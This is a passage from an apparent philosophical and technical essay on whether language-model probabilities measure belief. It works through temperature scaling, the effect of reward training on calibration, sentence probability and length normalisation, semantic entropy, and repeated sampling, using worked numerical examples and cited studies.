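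T = 1 is the only temperature at which, in general, splitting an option into two equal ones doesn't change its total probability. At temperature T, an option with probability $2p$ has weight $(2p)^{1/T}$ before normalization. If we split it into two options with probability $p$ each, their combined weight is $2p^{1/T}$. The two weights are equal only if $2^{1/T} = 2$, which requires T = 1.

In the 391 example, the trouble comes from a capital letter. "Yes" has a probability of .50, "yes" .04 and "No" .30. Normalising first and then rescaling to T = 0.5 gives the .764 mentioned above. Rescaling the single tokens first and then normalising gives

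$$\frac{.50^2 + .04^2}{.50^2 + .04^2 + .30^2} \approx .737$$

If the model had split the .54 evenly between the two spellings, the result would be .618, which is less than the .643 at T = 1, even though a lower temperature is supposed to favour the leading answer.

Longer replies complicate this further because programs apply the temperature to each token separately rather than to the reply as a whole. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" (probability .6) or "No" (.4). After "Yes" it adds a full stop or an exclamation mark with equal probability, and after "No" it always adds a full stop.

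| Reply | T = 1 | T = 0.5, token by token | T = 0.5, whole replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | .30 | .346 | .265 |
| "Yes!" | .30 | .346 | .265 |
| "No." | .40 | .308 | .471 |
| Both "Yes" replies together | .60 | .692 | .529 |

Token-by-token rescaling and whole-reply rescaling give the same probabilities only at T = 1. As T approaches 0, the token-by-token method gives all the probability to "Yes", while the whole-reply method gives it all to "No.", the most probable single reply. Whole-reply rescaling has one theoretical advantage. Cao and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that it can make a model's entropy match its log loss without increasing the log loss. But it requires a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute.

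The additivity argument has a condition, though, because the answers to separate questions may be inconsistent even though the probabilities in a single distribution always add up. Suppose we ask three yes-or-no questions, one about each author, and the normalised probabilities of "yes" are .5 for Ann, .155 for Bea and .059 for Carl. If exactly one of them wrote the pamphlet, these should sum to 1, but they sum to .714. Rescaling to T = 2 changes them to .5, .3 and .2, which do sum to 1, so additivity favours T = 2 in this case.

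So the argument supports T = 1 only if the unscaled numbers are coherent, and Braun's finding that models tend to reject whatever a question asserts gives some reason to doubt that. One could look for the temperature that makes a model's answers most coherent, but this can erase the model's opinions. If a model gives .4 to a proposition and .4 to its negation, raising the temperature brings the sum closer to 1 only by pushing both numbers towards .5, and the sum never quite reaches 1.

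### What rewards do to the scale

The training argument is about next-token prediction, and the models people use have been through post-training too. In one common form of it, the developer gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and also penalises the model for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{ref}$ that it started as. The penalty is a KL divergence with a weight of $\beta$, so the aim is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

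$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

To solve this, define a new distribution $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranged, this says that $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting that into the first formula gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

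The first term is fixed, and the sum in the second is again a KL divergence, which is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best distribution is therefore proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. For a yes-or-no question, its log-odds at T = 1 are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{yes})}{\pi^*(\text{no})} = \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{ref}(\text{no})} + \frac{r(\text{yes}) - r(\text{no})}{\beta}$$

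The formula adds the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, to the old log-odds. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" odds of 1.8 to 1, as in the 391 example, and "yes" earns .2 more reward because raters like agreeable answers. The probability of "yes" then rises from .643 to .930 if $\beta$ = .1, but only to .830 if $\beta$ = .2. Neither the raters' taste nor the developer's choice of $\beta$ is evidence about 391. Even if the raters reward only true answers, $\beta$ still determines how far the probability moves.

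Training on rewards removes the main argument for T = 1. The probabilities no longer minimise a proper scoring rule, so we can't argue that training has corrected them towards the actual frequencies of anything. Changing the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because dividing the log-odds by T scales the reference model's log-odds and the shift due to the reward by the same factor. If the reference model gave "yes" a probability of .5 and the reward favoured "yes", no finite temperature will bring the probability back to .5. A single temperature could undo the effect of the rewards only if the difference in reward were proportional to the reference model's log-odds on every question.

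Real training stops short of this optimum, and some methods use other objectives, so the formula is an idealisation. But *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) describes a similar tendency in widely used reinforcement-learning methods. Each update raises the probability of answers with even a slight reward advantage, until the model is nearly certain of them.

### Fitting the temperature to data

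Engineers rescale probabilities so that answers given a probability of .75 are right three times out of four. The usual method is temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Chuan Guo and colleagues, made it popular in 2017. Engineers record the model's probabilities on questions with known answers, then choose the temperature that minimises log loss on those questions. For example, if a model gives its answer a probability of .9 on each of 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right, the fitted temperature is 2, because that turns .9 into .75.

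Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test forecasters. A forecaster passes if the best-fitting temperature is 1. A higher temperature means the forecasts vary too much, and a lower one means they vary too little. Mattei and Loureiro show that fitting T makes the average log loss on the questions equal to the expected log loss under the model's rescaled probabilities. Rescaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same.

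Early results suggested that base models hardly needed rescaling. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models could judge whether their own answers were true, and that their calibration improved with more examples in the prompt. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

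Later work has confirmed this on many models. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers by confidence into groups, usually ten, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured it for six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average error was .062 for the base versions and .220 for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format. Most of the increase remained without the chat format, so the post-training itself was mainly responsible.

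Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found errors of .017 to .097 for five base models on factual questions, and .262 to .400 for their post-trained versions. They measured confidence as a per-token average over the whole answer. This average can be high just because an answer contains many predictable words, so a chattier style might explain part of the gap. But when they gave both versions of three models the same bare prompts, the post-trained versions still gave wrong answers with a confidence of at least .95 between 4 and 14 times as often as the base versions.

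The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. Xie and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it further on the same tasks in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model example answers and minimises log loss on them, cut its calibration error from .163 to .034. Reinforcement learning cut the error only to .135, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, cut it to .117. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that these last two methods degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but both slightly reduced its calibration error, a reduction they attribute to higher accuracy.

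The most striking change was that the scores moved away from 0 and 1. On trivia questions, the starting model's confidence in its answer was between .1 and .9 only about 6% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, that rose to about 82%, although accuracy hardly changed (54% before, 53% after). The new scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, so the fine-tuning did more than rescale the old scores.

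Training with log loss does not guarantee calibration, though, if the example answers differ in kind from those in the test. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error of 14.9% on medical questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning only. Adding preference optimisation raised it to 25.1%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning made almost no difference.

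Temperature scaling repairs some of this damage, but unevenly. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, give the calibration errors of three post-trained models before and after it, on a trivia set and on MMLU:

| Model | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .173 | .023 | .107 | .031 |
| Olmo 2 7B | .212 | .029 | .247 | .171 |
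| Qwen2.5 7B | .341 | .090 | .257 | .226 |

### Can calibration identify a credence?

One could take the fitted temperature to show what a post-trained model believes. If the model assigns its answers a probability of .9 and is right 75% of the time, perhaps its credence was .75 all along and T = 1 was the wrong scale.

A believer can be overconfident. Someone who says she is 90% sure, bets accordingly, and is right 75% of the time has a credence of .9 and is badly calibrated. Replacing her .9 with .75 would improve the forecast but give a less accurate description of her state of mind. Calling her overconfident presupposes that her degree of belief can differ from her rate of success. If we defined credences as whatever numbers come out calibrated, no model could be overconfident, and we could no longer say that post-training makes models so.

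A fitted temperature also depends on facts that the model may have no information about. Suppose a model gives the favourite a probability of .9 in each of 100 upcoming football matches. If 75 favourites win, the fitted temperature is 2 and the rescaled probability is .75. If 95 win, the temperature is about .75 and the rescaled probability is .95. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see how its degree of belief before the matches could differ.

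The best temperature also depends on the choice of questions. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a model gets every question in the set right, the best temperature is in effect zero, which turns every probability into certainty. Fitted on a set of easy sums that the model always gets right, the temperature would turn its .643 for "391 is prime" into 1. Fitted on a harder set where the best temperature was 3, it would give .549. Luo and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, which makes sense if the aim is good forecasts. But if the rescaled probabilities were the model's credences, its confidence in a proposition would depend on which subject someone had assigned the proposition to.

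Even perfect calibration doesn't determine the credences. If 17 of 24 numbers are prime, a forecaster who gives each number a 17/24 probability of being prime is perfectly calibrated on that set. So is a forecaster who has factored them all and gives the primes a probability of 1 and the rest 0.

Rescaled probabilities are sometimes implausible as credences. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling to the confidence that a model reported on medical questions and found a best temperature of about 47.9, which turns a report of 99% into 52.4%. This probably means that the model's reports carry little information about whether it is right, rather than that the model is almost undecided when it reports 99%. The lower figure may still help someone decide whether to trust the model.

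Luo and colleagues choose a temperature without using known answers. They pick the one that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to those of its base version, using only questions on which the two pick the same answer. Where they disagree, the base version may give the post-trained model's answer so little probability that the best temperature is infinite. For Gemma 3 12B, this method reduced the calibration error on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.7% they got with known answers. One could see this as returning the model's probabilities to the scale they had before post-training.

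But another company's model works just as well. Luo and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0% by matching it to the base version of Google's Gemma 3. Gemma's probabilities contain no record of what GPT-4o believes, so they presumably improve the forecasts by providing an estimate of how hard the questions are.

Good calibration is still evidence that a model's probabilities measure its confidence. If they match how often its answers are correct across many subjects without any fitting, as those of base models often do, they must reflect a good deal of information about which answers are true. Poor calibration is harder to interpret, because a post-trained model may be overconfident, or its probabilities at T = 1 may no longer measure its confidence. Rewarding correct answers can push a probability towards 1 even when the model is unsure, and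 *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks also favour guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

There is also direct evidence that factors other than belief affect these probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The probability of "true" was .158 higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user. But a person might show the same bias, and we would call it a bias in her beliefs.

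Rescaling would be simplest to justify if post-training multiplied all of a model's log-odds by the same factor, because one temperature should then restore calibration on every subject. But *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that a temperature fitted on one set of questions usually failed to improve calibration on others. Post-training therefore removes the justification for T = 1 without justifying any other single temperature.

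## Does the probability of a whole sentence measure belief in it?

The probability of "yes" is only available when there is a yes-or-no question. The probability of a whole text could also cover open-ended questions and statements that don't answer a question. On this proposal, a model's credence that 391 is prime is the probability it assigns to the text "391 is prime", or to a full answer to that effect. This sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the text.

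Suppose the model in the 391 example starts its reply with "Yes" (.50), as before, and might continue to "Yes, 391 is prime." If the comma has a probability of .50, "391" has .90, and the last three tokens have .95 each, the whole reply has a probability of about .193. The other .307 of the .50 goes to replies such as "Yes." and "Yes, it is." The probability drops from .50 to .193 because the model could phrase its answer in several ways, and none of the drop reflects doubt about whether 391 is prime.

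### What the number depends on besides belief

Length usually has the largest effect on a sentence's probability. If each token has a probability of .6, a five-token sentence has a probability of about .078, and a ten-token sentence about .006. If these were credences, a model would have low credence in almost every long sentence, however obvious.

The probability of a sentence also depends on its topic and word choice. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat this probability as the result of how likely someone is to express the sentence's message and how likely they are to make a grammatical mistake in doing so. A good model of English should therefore assign a higher probability to "He went to the store" than to "Cordelia went to the store", because Cordelia is a rare name. GPT-2, an early model, even assigned a higher probability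 to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about a single moon.

These probabilities again concern what people write, not what is true. Someone who saw Cordelia go to the store is certain that she went, even if her rare name makes the sentence improbable. People also seldom write down what everyone already knows.

The probability of a sentence also depends on how many other ways there are to say the same thing, an effect that *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) made well known. Because the probabilities of all texts must sum to 1, "Bathtub" takes probability away from "Whirlpool bath" even when both would be correct. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A." In another example, about why a bar closed, "it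 was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first was about 55 times as probable, though the two are almost equally good explanations.

### "Or" and "and"

Sequence probabilities also break the rules for combining propositions. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a string gives the probability that the model's text begins with that string, whatever follows. Any text that begins with "Ann wrote it or Bea did" also begins with "Ann wrote it". In general,

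$$P(\text{"A or B"}) \le P(\text{"A"})$$

Coherent credence in "A or B" must be at least as high as credence in A, because "A or B" is true in every possibility where A is true. But the probability a model gives a string can't be higher than the probability it gives the string's opening words. If a model begins with "Ann wrote it" half the time, and continues with "or Bea did" in 4% of those cases, then "Ann wrote it or Bea did" gets .02 and "Ann wrote it" gets .5. The two can be equal only if the model never writes "A" without adding "or B".

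Sentence probabilities can also violate the rule that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. "A and B" can't be more probable than "A", because every text that begins with "A and B" also begins with "A". But it can be more probable than "B". Suppose the model begins a text with "Ann wrote it" half the time, continues that with "and Bea printed it" 10% of the time, and hardly ever begins a text with "Bea printed it". Then the conjunction has a probability of .05, while "Bea printed it" has a probability near zero.

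Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, avoid counting continuations by including the end-of-text token in the sequence. In their example, a model asked about St. Peter's Basilica begins its answer with "vatican" with probability .8. It then stops with probability .6 or adds "city" with probability .4. The complete answer "vatican" therefore has a probability of .48, "vatican city" has .32, and all other answers together have .2.

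Different complete texts are mutually exclusive outcomes, so their probabilities in a given context sum to at most 1, and two of them can't both exceed .5. But a well-informed model should have a credence near 1 that Paris is in France and also a credence near 1 that Rome is in Italy. Sequence probability therefore can't serve as a credence in free-standing statements. It is more promising for answers to a single question, because most of those do exclude one another, though some, such as "vatican" and "vatican city", don't.

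### Length normalisation

The usual way to correct for length is to take the $n$th root of the probability of an $n$-token text, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A text whose tokens each have probability .6 then scores .6, whether it has five tokens or ten. *LUMOS* (2026) uses this normalised score to measure how strongly a model favours a particular answer.

The normalised scores are no longer probabilities. Suppose a question has exactly two possible answers, each with probability .5, and one is a single token long and the other two. Their normalised scores are .5 and $\sqrt{.5} \approx .707$, which sum to 1.207. Dividing by the sum gives .414 and .586, so the model now seems to favour the longer answer, though it gives both equally often. If the shorter answer had probability .6 and the longer one .4, their scores would be .6 and .632, so the less probable answer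 would score higher. These distortions depend on how the developer split words into tokens. A vocabulary that contained the longer answer as one token would remove them without changing how often the model gives either answer.

In the 391 example, "Yes, 391 is prime." has six tokens, so normalizing for length raises its score from .193 to about .760. That is higher than the .50 for "Yes" alone, even though the model must write "Yes" before it can write the rest of the reply.

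Predictable words inflate a sentence's normalised score. Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "Paris" a probability of .3. In a full-sentence answer, each of the five tokens in "The capital of France is" might have a probability of .95, followed by "Paris" at .3. The sentence's normalised score is then about .784, though the probability of "Paris" is still .3. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out that a single unusual word can also lower the score of a whole answer.

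In practice, averaging per token tends to overcorrect for length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and arithmetic, with 2,000 items from each dataset. As outputs got longer, the model seemed less confident by raw sequence probability but more confident by the per-token average. Translation quality mostly did not depend on length, so neither trend was justified there. Longer arithmetic solutions were wrong more often, while longer summaries were slightly better.

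Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a straight line to the scores as a function of length, separately for each task, and keep only each score's distance from the line. For summaries and arithmetic, they add back the trend in quality. The adjusted scores predicted errors better. But a sentence's adjusted score depends on which other texts are in the dataset, and these presumably don't affect the model's degree of belief in the sentence.

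Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, say that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. They read it as assuming that uncertainty does not, on average, depend on length, which is sometimes roughly true.

Length normalisation works well for ranking candidate answers, though not on every test. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage, Holtzman and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 chose correctly 57.6% of the time by raw probability and 77.2% by the per-token average. On a set of easy science questions, however, averaging lowered its accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0%.

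Even a perfect ranking would not supply credences. Squaring every score would leave the ranking unchanged but turn a .7 into a .49, a much weaker degree of belief. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses the normalised score only as one piece of evidence for estimating the probability of success, because a model can assign a high probability to a fluent falsehood.

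Whether the distinction matters in practice depends on how the scores are used. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) acknowledges that normalised scores are no longer the model's probabilities of producing its answers. Using them in the paper's uncertainty measure made little difference for short answers about images but gave the best results of all the methods on longer texts.

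Normalisation matters a great deal when the scores have to sum like probabilities. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues sampled answers to 500 trivia questions and measured uncertainty by the probability left over for answers they had not seen. With raw probabilities and the end token, this predicted errors about as well as a standard measure. With normalised scores and no end token, it was the worst method they tried, and it became much worse as they drew more samples. They changed the normalisation and the end token together, so normalisation may not be the only cause, but it can make the remainder negative. In the two-answer example, the remainder would be 1 − 1.207, or −0.207.

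### Comparison with a baseline prompt

Another repair is to ask how much the question raises the probability of an answer. Holtzman and colleagues divide the probability of answer $y$ after the full question $x$ by its probability after a short prompt that gives only the type of task:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

In the example of the bar, $x$ is "The bar closed because" and the short prompt is "because". A long or oddly worded answer is improbable after both, so much of the penalty for its wording cancels out. They suggest that length normalisation may work partly for the same reason. If all tokens are about equally common, the number of tokens is a rough measure of how improbable a text is on its own.

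They tested the method on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. The method came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model. It raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%.

Holtzman and colleagues tried to show that competition between wordings was the cause by reversing the questions in one of the sets. In the original version, they scored "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, they scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is the same for both options, so their wordings no longer compete. They report that raw probability does better on the reversed questions, but their results show this for only four of the eight models. The largest GPT-3 got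 slightly worse, falling from 85.2% to 83.6%. The method clearly raised accuracy, but this experiment is weak evidence about the cause.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) calculated an upper limit on how often competition could change a model's answer. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of .55 and "puddle" has .35, only .10 is left for all other texts. Even if every one of them meant "puddle", that answer would reach only .45 and still lose. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have changed the answers of models trained to follow instructions in at most 5% of cases. For models that benefited from seeing the options, dividing by the baseline generally lowered accuracy.

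The ratio measures how much the question supports an answer, and an answer can gain a lot of support while remaining unlikely. The ratio therefore isn't a credence, and Wiegreffe and colleagues note that it can exceed 1. Suppose a list of symptoms raises the probability of "a cold" from .5 to .9, and that of a rare disease from .001 to .05. The ratios are 1.8 and 50, so the method picks the rare disease. The correction is fair if the disease started at .001 because its name is long, but it discards information the model has learned if the disease started there because few people have it, and the ratio is the same in both cases.

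### Adding up texts with the same meaning

Kuhn and colleagues deal with competing wordings more directly. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (.5), "It's Paris" (.4) or "London" (.1). The first two mean the same in this context, so the model gives the answer Paris, in one wording or another, with a probability of .9. For a group $c$ of texts that share a meaning,

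$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

The last two principles for "yes" added up the probabilities of all ways of assenting, and this extends that method to any question. It also removes the need to correct for length, because the low probability of a long wording is added to the same total as the probabilities of the short ones.

Kuhn and colleagues use the group probabilities to compute semantic entropy, $-\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$. It is 0 if all answers mean the same thing and grows as the model spreads its probability over more meanings. In the example, the entropy over separate texts is .94, and the entropy over meanings is .33. Semantic entropy describes uncertainty about the question as a whole, so the candidate for a credence that Paris is the capital is that answer's group probability, .9.

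"Semantic Uncertainty" estimates semantic entropy from ten sampled answers to each question, because nobody can list every text with a given meaning. A smaller model grouped the answers, putting two together if each implied the other, given the question. With a 30-billion-parameter OPT model on trivia questions, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 83% of the time. The sampled answers had an average of 3.89 different meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right.

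*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) repeated this on 30 combinations of models and tasks. The average success rate was 79.0% with semantic entropy and 69.1% with an entropy calculated over separate texts using length-normalised probabilities.

These tests measure how well the method predicts errors, which is only indirect evidence about belief. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of 0, so the method misses the error. But if the model is sincerely and confidently mistaken, 0 is the correct measure of its uncertainty.

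Nakkiran and colleagues provide better evidence for the sums themselves. They sampled 50 answers per question, had another model reduce each to a short standard form, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Measured this way, base models were well calibrated whether they had to answer in a word or in a full sentence. A single sentence usually has a much lower probability than a single word, so raw sequence probabilities could hardly have matched accuracy in both cases.

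Many researchers nonetheless normalise for length before adding probabilities. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), for example, computes semantic entropy from per-token averages and then rescales the groups to sum to 1. This can badly distort the totals. A ten-token sentence with a probability of .001 has a normalised score of about .501, so one rare wording would add about as much to its group's total as the one-token answer "Paris" with a probability of .5.

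### Who decides which texts mean the same?

In most experiments, another model sorts the answers by meaning, and people check some of the results. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. They add in a note that theories of meaning are contested.

Testing whether two answers imply each other gives odd results for mathematics if the test is applied strictly. "391 is not prime" and "7 is prime" are both true in every possibility, so each logically implies the other, yet nobody would count them as the same answer. The sorting model avoids this problem only because it uses an everyday sense of what follows from what.

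Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the method failed. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The exact date implies the year but not the other way round, so the method put the answers in two groups and treated the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that grouping answers takes context and judgement.

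A more principled way to get a credence is to start from a proposition and add up the probabilities of all the answers that imply it. All three answers imply that the launch was in 1998, and two of them imply that it was on 1 October. The credences would be 1 and at least two thirds, so the model would not count as uncertain about the year. This also fixes the problem with "or", because every answer that implies A also implies "A or B".

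But it doesn't fully restore coherence. Suppose exactly one person wrote the pamphlet, and the model answers "Ann" with a probability of .4, "Bea" with .3, "Ann or Bea" with .1 and "Carl" with .2. The answers that imply "Ann or Bea" add up to .8, but those for Ann and for Bea separately add up to only .7. Someone has to decide how to divide the .1, or else accept degrees of belief that are not additive. (Evidence theory, which Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues recommend for future work on unseen answers, allows the latter.)

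*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* has the evaluator choose the grouping and declare it before seeing the results. For instance, "urgent review" (.45) and "immediate escalation" (.15) might both count as urgent, for a total of .60. If a reworded prompt changes their probabilities to .20 and .40, the total is still .60. This total is not the final estimate, since calibration on other cases may change it to .51. The paper disclaims any access to the model's "true belief".

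The meanings of English words mostly determine which texts imply that the launch was in 1998, so an evaluator can't group texts at will. But if the model used a word in its own way, relying on the word's usual meaning would lead the evaluator to misread it. A model that consistently wrote "billion" for a million million would seem to have false beliefs about large numbers when only its vocabulary was unusual. To sort its answers correctly, the evaluator has to work out what the model means and what it believes together, as Lewis's interpreter does.

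Where usage is ordinary, we can calculate how much people could disagree about the sum. If the texts that clearly mean Paris have a total probability of .90 and the doubtful ones have .03, the sum lies between .90 and .93, whoever sorts them. How someone sorts the doubtful texts matters much more when those texts have most of the probability, as with the model that answers "Probably" nine times out of ten.

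## Does asking the same question many times reveal a degree of belief?

Some companies don't show users their models' token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. Keeling and Street call this method consistency-based estimation. In their example, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 independent trials has a credence of about 95% that he directed it. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its credence that Fincher directed it is about 40%.

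### What the frequency estimates

With plain sampling, every one-token answer is a random draw from the softmax distribution, so the share of each answer converges on its probability. In the 391 example, the combined share of "Yes" and "yes" converges on .54 among all answers and .643 among the yes and no answers. These are the additive and normalised yes-probabilities, so the answer frequency estimates an earlier candidate. For longer answers, it estimates the total probability of all the texts that the person counting treats as the same answer.

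The estimate has a sampling error. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, give its expected square as $p(1-p)/m$ for an answer with probability $p$ and $m$ draws. For 100 draws in the 391 example, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{.54 \times .46}{100}} \approx .05$$

About 95% of such experiments would give a share between .44 and .64. Halving the standard error requires four times as many draws, and a standard error of .01 requires about 2,500 draws.

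Researchers often use far fewer answers. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) derived confidence from 20 answers per question for most of its models and three for DeepSeek-R1. With three answers, the share can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and the typical error in the 391 example would be .29. The study calls its number a measure of answer stability, a more modest claim than calling it a degree of belief.

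The formula also assumes the draws are independent. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) notes that caching or shared randomness can make calls to a model correlated, which increases the error. If every pair of the 100 answers had a correlation of .05, the typical error would rise from .05 to .12.

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, compared frequencies with token probabilities. They had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate each of 96,800 journal articles five times, from one to four stars, and recorded the probabilities of the scores it could have given instead. These probabilities closely but not exactly matched how often ChatGPT gave those scores to the same articles in other runs.

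An answer's frequency was unlikely to match its probability exactly, because the probability changed between runs. In five runs of one request, the probability of three stars was 90%, 82%, 92%, 82% and 92%. For a service like this, the frequency converges on an average of the probabilities, so it shouldn't be compared with the probability from any single run.

The comparison also requires the same text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the per-token average probability of answers from five open models after different prompts. For the same answers, the mean was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced them. Some of this gap presumably arises because a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence. Still, a precise estimate from a hundred draws after one prompt can be far from the probability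 after another.

### How the settings change the frequency

Whoever runs the model can also change the frequencies without changing the model. These are the long-run shares of affirmative answers in the 391 example:

| Sampling settings | Share of all answers | Share of yes and no answers |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | .450 | .624 |
| T = 1 | .540 | .643 |
| T = 0.5 | .708 | .737 |
| T = 0.1 | .994 | .994 |
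| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | .625 | .625 |
| T = 1, top-p with p = .4 | 1 | 1 |

An experimenter who wanted the model to say "Yes" 95% of the time could set the temperature to about .17. Top-p sampling with p = .4 would leave only "Yes" to sample, so the model would look completely certain.

Keeling and Street propose avoiding these distortions with plain sampling at T = 1, but not everyone can do this because some providers hide the settings. Jhang (2026) could not fully observe the sampling controls of several commercial interfaces used in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*.

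Even where one can follow this procedure, it yields only an estimate of the yes-probability at T = 1, so the doubts about that temperature after post-training still apply. Keeling and Street are more hopeful about frequencies than about output probabilities. This is hard to defend for one-token answers, because their objections to output probabilities apply to frequencies too. Anyone counting 100 answers about 391 has to decide how to treat the six or so that are "Probably", and rewording the question can change the count.

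### Does variation show uncertainty?

As Keeling and Street concede, nobody has described a mechanism that would make a model's answers vary in proportion to its doubt.

When asked the same question many times, people don't usually vary their answers to match their degree of belief. Someone who is 70% sure that 391 is prime may say "yes" every time, because she thinks it the more likely answer. By her own estimate, this gives her a 70% chance of being right. If she said "yes" at random 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, her chance would be only .7² + .3², or 58%. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* cites several authors who think that people should assert whichever answer they find most likely. Someone who follows that rule will say "yes" every time, whether her credence is .51 or .99.

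The same point affects another of Thelwall and Yang's findings. They also asked ChatGPT for the percentage likelihood that an article belonged in each category from one to four stars, and its most common reply was 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. More than 90% of its scores for those articles were three stars, and Thelwall and Yang count the mismatch with 40% against the percentages. But they had asked about the article's quality, not how often ChatGPT would choose each score. A model that gave three stars a 40% likelihood, more than any other score, could choose three stars every time without contradicting itself.

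A better reason to distrust those percentages is that ChatGPT gave exactly the same four numbers in more than half of its replies about articles in the health and life sciences. It is unlikely to have assessed so many different papers identically, so the repetition looks like a default response. An answer that a model repeats without variation may therefore not reflect any degree of confidence.

A model can also repeat a mistake. Zhou and colleagues split the expected squared difference between an answer's frequency and its truth value $t$ (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) into two parts:

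$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m} + (p - t)^2$$

In the 391 example, with 100 draws, the first part for "yes" is about .0025 and the second is .2916. More draws reduce only the first part. If the model said "yes" with probability .98, nearly every sample would repeat the error, and we couldn't tell from the frequency alone whether this was a confident mistake or a habit of saying "yes".

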